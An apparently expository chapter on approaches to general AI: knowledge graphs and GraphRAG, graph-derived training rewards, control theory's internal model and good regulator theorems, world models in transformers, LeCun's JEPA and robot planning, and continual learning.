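Antisymmetric relations, such as "before" or "causes", hold in only one direction and form the backbone of the graph. Symmetric relations, such as "is like", add further structure. Latapie and Kilic argue that a system corrupts its knowledge if it mixes up levels or the two types of relation. TransE's trouble with marriage shows that the type of relation matters. However, Latapie and Kilic's list of antisymmetric relations includes happy and sad, which are a pair of opposites, not a relation between two items.

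They tested the framework on a picture of shop shelves, which image-processing programs reduced to 152 rectangles (107 products, 16 shelves and 29 other things). A symbolic reasoner then classified the rectangles with four hand-written rules, one of which says that a rectangle aligned with a shelf can also be a shelf. The reasoner got 46.30% right when it received all 1,478 statements about the rectangles at once, and 94.73% when it worked on one neighbourhood at a time and combined the results.

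Labelling every rectangle a product would have scored 70%, so the first figure is a very low baseline. The improvement shows that dividing the problem helped, but the experiment did not test whether the levels or the two types of relation contributed, and it provides very little evidence about AGI.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the idea. It promotes the framework on its blog as a promising solution for retail and smart cities, among other uses, though it admits that it is too early to know whether the approach is right. A later version, *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), concedes that creative problem solving may require mixing levels of abstraction, which considerably weakens the original rule.

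### Training on paths through a graph

A graph can also supply training data. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, turned paths through a medical graph into multiple-choice questions. A path might lead from a symptom to a disease to a drug. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on 24,660 questions, each based on a path of one to three links. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions to most of the questions, then was trained on the remaining 5,000 by reinforcement learning.

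A correct answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The model also received a reward for its written reasoning:

min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3, 1.5)

Coverage is the share of the words naming items on the path that also appear in the model's reasoning. The model gets the extra 0.3 only if at least two of these words appear, and a further penalty discourages repetition. The trained model did much better than the base model on questions with four or five links, although it was trained only on shorter ones. Kansal and Jha report that it also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions.

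The gains suggest that practice on short chains can carry over to longer ones. But the reward scores the reasoning only on whether it mentions the right items, not on whether it connects them correctly. A wrong answer that mentions all of them earns 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer that mentions none. The training and test questions also came from different paths in the same graph, so the model had practised on that graph's way of describing medicine, unlike its larger competitors.

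Kansal and Jha see their result as evidence against the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning abilities. Yue's team compared models over many attempts per problem. That comparison would be almost meaningless for Kansal and Jha's four-option questions, because repeated guessing soon finds the right answer.

Belova and colleagues, including Kansal and Jha, want to extend this approach to many fields. Small specialist models would each train on the graph or formal language of one field, and another small model would assign questions to them. They argue that such a "society" could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary. The medical result supports the training method in one field, but it doesn't show that people could build good graphs for fields with less settled knowledge, or that the assigning model could handle questions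 that fit no specialist.

### Retrieving text or retrieving a graph

Other systems use a graph while they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Graph-based versions, often called GraphRAG, first build a graph of items and relations from the documents, then add the relevant part to the prompt as text.

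Suppose someone asks where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. A plain search will find pages about the song, but a page about Yoko Ono's childhood may share few words with the question. The graph connects the song to that page through John Lennon. If the question is when the song came out, one passage is enough and the graph doesn't help.

This agrees with *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), which describes plain retrieval as suited to quick access to separate facts, and graphs to questions about connected events, causes or themes. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han (2025) tested both on question answering and summarization under the same conditions and also found that each has its own strengths.

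However, many reported successes of graphs are hard to interpret. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that researchers usually have a language model pick the better of two answers, without checking whether the retrieved part of the graph contained the necessary facts. If it did not, the answering model may have supplied them from its weights, making a failed search look successful. Testing with invented facts, like those of Balesni and colleagues, would prevent this. A fair test would also include a model that can search several times without a graph, because it could look up the performer first and then the spouse.

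### Errors, exceptions and dates

A query gives an exact answer only if the triples are correct and complete. A missing triple may mean that a fact is false or that nobody entered it. Errors also accumulate along a path, much as they do in LeCun's argument about long texts. If 95% of triples are right and errors are independent, a five-link path is entirely right only about 77% of the time.

Many facts also need a date. John Lennon was married to Cynthia Powell before he married Yoko Ono, so a graph that contains both marriages without dates returns two spouses for him. Designers can add dates by making each marriage an item with its own links to the partners, the start and the end, but this makes queries longer. Rules also have exceptions. Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which is now Kaliningrad in Russia, and the rule about birthplaces would wrongly imply that he was born in Russia.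 Cyc handles such cases with default rules and explicit contexts, which is partly why it took so much work.

Language models have made knowledge graphs much cheaper to build, because they can extract triples from documents. But they make mistakes, such as merging two people who have the same name. A graph built this way is closer to a record of the network's own output, which programs can search and people can correct, than to an independent source of the structure that networks lack. Such a record could still be valuable because it can last from one conversation to the next, although Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard it as another workaround for missing long-term memory.

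A graph also can't guarantee correctness as a proof checker can, because it will store a false triple unless the triple conflicts with a rule. The graph makes the error easier to find and fix, but someone still has to check the triple against the world.

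## Control theory, world models and planning

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and acting on the result. A thermostat does this continuously, so its errors don't last, whereas a false triple stays in a knowledge graph until someone checks it against the world. Critics of current AI have taken two ideas from control theory. The first is that good control requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, particularly after a given action. The second is a method of planning with such a model.

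Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to video generators and learned simulators, and a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. This makes it easy to claim either that a system has a world model or that it lacks one.

### Feedback with and without a memory

Suppose a cold store is x degrees above its target temperature. Each minute half of the excess disappears, a leak adds one degree, and a cooling unit changes the temperature by u:

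x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + 1

With the unit switched off, x settles at 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again.

Feedback makes the action depend on the measured result. Under the rule u = −0.5x, the unit cools harder as the store gets warmer. Putting this rule into the equation gives x(t + 1) = 1, so the store stays one degree too warm. Some excess warmth has to remain, or the unit would stop cooling. A stronger rule, u = −kx with k > 0.5, leaves an error of 1/(0.5 + k). But once k reaches 1.5, the corrections overshoot so much that x never settles, so the steady error is always more than half a degree.

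A controller with a memory, z, does better:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − z(t)

z(t + 1) = z(t) + 0.25x(t)

| Minute | Error without memory | Error with memory | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The memory grows as long as the store is too warm and stops growing when the error is zero. By then z equals 1, the size of the leak, although the controller was never given that value. If the leak tripled, z would rise to 3. If the cooling unit lost a fifth of its power, z would settle at 1.25, and the error would still go to zero.

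Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general result of this kind, the internal model principle, for linear systems in 1976. If a controller acts on the measured error and holds it at exactly zero, even when the system's properties change slightly, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a memory like z as the familiar example.

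The copy in the cold store is simple. A constant leak stays the same from one minute to the next, and so does z when the error is zero. If the leak grew by 0.1 degrees per minute, z would have to grow at the same rate. That means 0.25x = 0.1, so there would be a permanent error of 0.4 degrees. Removing that error requires a second memory that tracks steady growth. A leak that rose and fell with the outdoor temperature would need a memory that oscillates at the same frequency.

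The internal model principle does not apply to every successful controller. One of its conditions is that the controller runs without outside information while the error is zero. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the usual assumptions and find one of them hard to motivate.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Imran Thobani objects to the word "model". Thobani describes a bicycle riding over bumpy ground. Each height of the ground gives the suspension spring a different length, so the spring's length mirrors the height, and Thobani argues that the spring therefore meets the principle's criteria for an internal model. But the spring doesn't predict the road, and Thobani would reserve the term for something that makes predictions an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Wonham also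 makes modest claims for the principle, which in this form captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation open.

### The good regulator theorem

Cognitive scientists and roboticists often cite an older and broader claim. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible:

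H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary. With logarithms to base 2, two equally common outcomes have an entropy of 1, a 90:10 split has 0.47, and an outcome that never varies has 0.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in the same state the regulator's response sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to another.
2. Making the more common of these outcomes even more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not one of the best.
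3. In the best regulators, all responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
4. Designers can then drop all but one of these responses, which makes R a function of S.

In this theorem, a "model" is just a function from states to responses, and the function can ignore the state. Thobani gives the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball always goes in. The simplest successful golfer holds the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. This angle counts as a model of the hole's position, although it would be the same wherever the hole was. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result, since a regulator that always misses also has an entropy of zero.

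The title also claims more than Conant and Ashby proved, which is that model-like regulators are among the best. They acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator has complete information about the state, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the state.

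Wentworth proposes a repair in which information arrives in two parts, and the regulator has to store something from the first part until the second arrives. Suppose someone hears a weather forecast in the morning and learns only in the afternoon which decision to make. Taking an umbrella might make sense if the chance of rain is above 20%, and cancelling a picnic if it is above 60%. If any threshold could come up, the person has to remember the probability itself. More generally, a regulator that stores as little as possible but must be ready for a rich enough range of decisions has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's states, which is a model in a meaningful sense.

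Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from its sensors. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. The theorem can therefore account for the many simple robots that do their job with no apparent model, but designers cannot use it to determine whether a robot needs a substantial one.

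### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more informative theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that chooses an action based on the current situation and a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. If the agent is competent at enough such goals, an outsider can work out from its choices how the environment behaves. As in Wentworth's repair, the result depends on the variety of tasks.

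Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 70% of its pushes, and an outsider wants to find this rate without watching any pushes. The outsider has the robot choose between two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if at most k of its next ten pushes open the door. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if more than k do.

| k | Chance of success, left | Chance of success, right | Best button |
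|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches buttons between k = 6 and k = 7, so the outsider can infer that about seven pushes in ten succeed. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

Real agents make mistakes. Let p be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and n the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

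√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. An agent that manages longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model. That model can still be badly wrong about rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the maximum error with 10,001 subgoals is about 0.00015, which is larger than the probability itself.

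The proof needs several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
- The agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random.
- The limit on failures holds for goals with several steps.

The last assumption matters most. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get the next step right need not contain any information about these probabilities. In practice, the assumption can be relaxed somewhat. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agent failed completely at some goals, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agent did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and do not observe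 everything. For random choices, the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

Both sides of the debate about deep learning can use this result. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because a robot can sense the world directly. The theorem counts against his claim when goals have many steps, and Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build agents with explicit world models. But the theorem applies to agents of any design, so a network trained in the ordinary way already contains a world model if it is competent enough, and nobody needs to add one.

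The agent also "contains" a world model only in a weak sense. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because an outsider could query the table in the same way. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

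### Boards, streets and orbits

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which players put discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. They gave it the move lists of 20 million random games, but not the board or the rules. After training, it proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 turns. It did almost as well when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it could not have relied on memorized games.

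The researchers then trained a second, small network to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. When they altered the activity to represent a different disc on one square, Othello-GPT's proposed moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello-GPT had therefore learned to represent the board and used that representation to choose its moves. Richens and colleagues would not call this a full world model, because they require a world model to predict what happens next as well as describe the present.

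In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible. A network that has learned the map should allow the same next turns after any two routes that end at the same junction, but these networks often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's turns, it contained streets that don't exist. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from almost 100% to about two thirds.

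The theorem would lead us to expect this. Continuing a typical route mostly requires getting the next turn right, which a network can do without an accurate map. Handling detours requires reaching a destination from many unplanned places, and the networks without a good map did this badly. A network trained on random routes instead of efficient ones handled detours much better. Othello-GPT was also trained on random games. In both cases, an accurate model seems to have been more useful to the network because the training data covered many unusual situations.

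*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which Vafa wrote with several of the same researchers, tests this with planets. A transformer trained on the positions of planets predicted their orbits very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network whose internal model was Newton's should need few examples, because its representation would already contain the relevant quantities. According to Newton, the force between two masses falls with the square of their distance:

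F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The forces the network predicted followed a nonsensical formula instead. The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe because it measures which rule a network tends to adopt when a few examples fit several. They report that networks that do better on the probe also do better at learning new tasks that depend on the same world model.

The size of the data set was not the obvious obstacle. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens and asks what caused it. It compares the successful predictions with the work of Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained why. Its own remedies are changes to the set-up that assume little about physics. One is to let the transformer use only the most recent positions. For short time steps of length h, Newton's law gives

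next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration

A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it, but a network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Under this restriction, the transformer did develop a representation of the force. The experiment shows again that an ordinary network can learn the intended rule if its design or data rule out the easier alternative. However, the researchers already knew Newton's law, which made it much easier to decide which restriction to try.

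### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, mainly because they learn from the wrong kind of data. In talks, he compares the amount of text used to train a large language model, about 10¹⁴ bytes, with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, the total is

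16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has received about as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text that would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. The child has learned that unsupported objects fall and that a toy behind a sofa still exists. LeCun argues that people rarely write such things down, so no amount of text can replace experience of the physical world.

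Bytes are a poor measure of useful information. Successive moments of vision are almost identical, while a sentence can sum up a year of someone's work. LeCun replies that this repetition makes vision so good for learning, because a learner can only predict data that contain regularities. But children who are blind from birth reason and plan like anyone else, so vision cannot be essential, though touch and movement might be. LeCun's comparison makes it plausible that text omits a lot, but doesn't show that general intelligence requires the missing information.

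His second argument concerns what a network should predict. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or to the right. The single prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of the two positions, which is on the ridge, where the ball won't be. A network trained this way to predict video pixel by pixel has the same problem with every leaf and shadow, so its pictures blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future, but they still use much of their capacity on details that don't matter for acting.

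LeCun's alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the present scene x and a later scene y into vectors, and a predictor network tries to get from one vector to the other. Training reduces the distance

| Predictor(Encoder(x)) − Encoder(y) |

The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the ball. But it could also output the same vector for every scene, which would make the distance zero and the network useless. A common way to prevent this is to compute the target vector with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

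His third complaint is that a language model produces its answer token by token, without comparing the consequences of different actions. He combines this with the argument about accumulating errors. The complaint applies better to a language model that answers at once than to one that writes out alternatives before deciding. Some language models, such as those that planned their moves in the ARC games with the Schema harness, now do something close to what he asks for.

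### Planning one step at a time

The planning method LeCun favours, model predictive control (MPC), has been in industrial use since the 1970s, notably in oil refineries. The controller repeats four steps:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It uses a model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over the next several steps.
3. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
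4. It measures the new state and plans again from there.

The last two steps protect the plan from errors in the model. Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres in moves of up to 1 metre, and each move covers only 90% of the intended distance. If the robot plans ten moves and carries them out without checking its position, it stops a metre short. If it measures its position after every move, it is at 9 metres after ten moves and 9.9 after eleven. It then plans a move of 10 centimetres and ends up 1 centimetre from the target. Its model is still wrong by 10%, but the error no longer builds up because each new move is planned from the robot's measured position.

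Looking several steps ahead lets a controller accept a temporary loss. A robot arm may have to move away from a cup to get round an obstacle, and a rule that always reduced the distance to the cup would leave it stuck. Rohrer's complaint in 2016 that networks could not plan was about this kind of situation. Model predictive control (MPC) needs an accurate model and a measure of success. Engineers write down the equations and the measure of success for a refinery, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to get them from somewhere else.

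### V-JEPA 2 and its rivals

Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested the whole approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The researchers first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict the vectors of missing parts of the videos. They then trained a predictor that also takes a robot arm's movements into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video without task labels.

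The system plans by model predictive control (MPC), using a learned model instead of an engineer's equations. It receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, and turns it into a vector. It then tests many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal vector. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

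The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. It could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for unfamiliar objects. People supplied intermediate pictures for these tasks because the system could not plan the whole sequence from the final picture alone. Planning a movement took about 16 seconds, and the results depended on the camera's position.

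*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats V-JEPA 2 as evidence for learning what is relevant and predictable instead of reconstructing every detail. The small amount of robot data is impressive, but the result also weakens LeCun's comparison with children. The network's million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the network could do far less with a cup than a four-year-old can. Its score for predicting people's next action in kitchen videos was the best at the time, but its top five guesses included the right action only about 40% of the time. Children also move, grasp and drop things while they watch, so the network may need experience of acting rather than more video.

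LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models. In March 2026 the company raised about $1 billion, which is evidence of investors' confidence but not yet of results. That month, he and several academic colleagues presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA with about 15 million weights that trains on a single graphics card. It learns directly from pixels, has a simpler safeguard against producing the same vector for every input, and plans much faster than systems built on large pretrained networks. This addresses engineering problems with JEPAs. The tests were simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place, and provide little evidence of the approach's generality.

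The main rivals are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on pictures and text. Further training teaches the network to output a robot's movements directly, usually without explicitly searching through possible futures. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed one such model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. These chores are more varied than moving a cup across a table, although the models also train on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2. Their success on physical tasks is some evidence against LeCun's view that language-based training is a dead end. He can reply that they imitate demonstrations and would fail at chores nobody had shown them.

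A third group combines the two approaches. In early 2026, researchers at Nvidia presented DreamZero, which starts from a video generator and predicts future pictures and movements together. They reported that it handled new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. This result supports LeCun's view that predicting the world helps robots generalize, but counts against his view that predicting pictures is a mistake. Nobody has compared all three approaches on the same robots with the same amount of data, so it is not yet clear which is best.

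LeCun rejects language models as the route to human-level AI, but he does not reject deep learning, so it is misleading to count him among its critics, as people often do. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer with about a billion weights, trained by gradient descent. The planner is the component that people added by hand, and it plays much the same role as the search in AlphaGo. LeCun's position on whether deep learning needs help is therefore close to Bengio's.

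### Closing the loop inside the network

Other researchers apply feedback to learning itself. Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, propose two principles. Parsimony concerns what to learn, which is a compact and well-organized representation of the data. Self-consistency concerns how to learn it, through a loop they call closed-loop transcription:

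1. An encoder turns an image x into a vector z.
2. A decoder turns z back into an image x′.
3. The same encoder turns x′ into a second vector z′.
4. Training uses the difference between z and z′ to correct the networks.

The system can therefore measure its error internally, without comparing images pixel by pixel. But if the encoder ignored colour, z and z′ would agree even when every red apple came back green. To address this, the method trains the encoder and decoder against each other. The encoder learns to make differences between x and x′ visible, and the decoder learns to remove them.

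Ma and colleagues present the two principles as a framework for intelligence in general, including the brain. Their main example is visual data, which is narrow support for such a broad claim. The loop also compares the system only with itself, whereas the thermometer in the cold store gives the controller the actual temperature. A system that checks only its own reconstructions can be perfectly consistent and still mispredict the results of its actions.

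### Weights that stop changing

The cold store controller's memory z changed from minute to minute, while the values 0.5 and 0.25 in its rule stayed fixed. Similarly, when a language model is in use, the text in its context changes and can hold new facts, but its weights stay fixed after training. The context is lost when the conversation ends, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero points for long-term memory storage.

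Adaptive control, which engineers have worked on since the 1950s, lets the fixed numbers change as well. Suppose the controller does not know how strong the cooling unit is. The real temperature follows

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + b·u(t) + 1

and the controller has an estimate of b. After each minute it compares its predicted temperature with the real one and corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (actual x − predicted x) × u

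Suppose the true b is 0.5, the estimate is 1 and η is 0.1. If x is 0 and the controller sets u to −2, it predicts −1, but the actual result is 0. The estimate changes to 1 + 0.1 × 1 × (−2) = 0.8, which is closer to the true value. This update is gradient descent on the squared prediction error, the same method that trains a network, but it continues while the system is in use.

Continuous learning can fail when the data stop varying. If the controller also doesn't know the size of the leak, and holds the store steady with u = −1, then b = 0.5 with a leak of 0.5 fits the measurements as well as b = 2 with a leak of 2. Good control has removed the variation that would distinguish these cases, so engineers sometimes add small disturbances to keep the estimates accurate. Marcus's copying network had the same problem with the last digit of even numbers, and a language model that learned from its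 users would have it with any topic they always raised in the same way.

Neural networks also tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a unit that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might learn to output 2 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. If it is then trained only to output 0 for (1, 0), gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output for (1, 1) drops to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would give the right output in both cases, but gradient descent finds them only if the old example stays in the training data. A common remedy is to mix old examples with new ones, but this takes a lot of computation when the old examples include most of the internet.

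A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a general agent can be reliable at long tasks only where someone or something has learned an accurate model of the environment. Where nobody can learn one in advance, the agent has to learn it while acting, and how fast it can try things out limits its progress. More computing power doesn't speed up trials that have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish or a customer to reply.

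Companies choose to freeze the weights of the language models they run, but deep learning does not require this. AlphaProof changes its weights while it works on a hard problem, and small transformers train on the worked examples of the ARC puzzles they have to solve. Both have a reliable signal to learn from, a proof checker for AlphaProof and correct examples for the transformers. A system that learned from everything its users typed would have to work out which of their statements were true.
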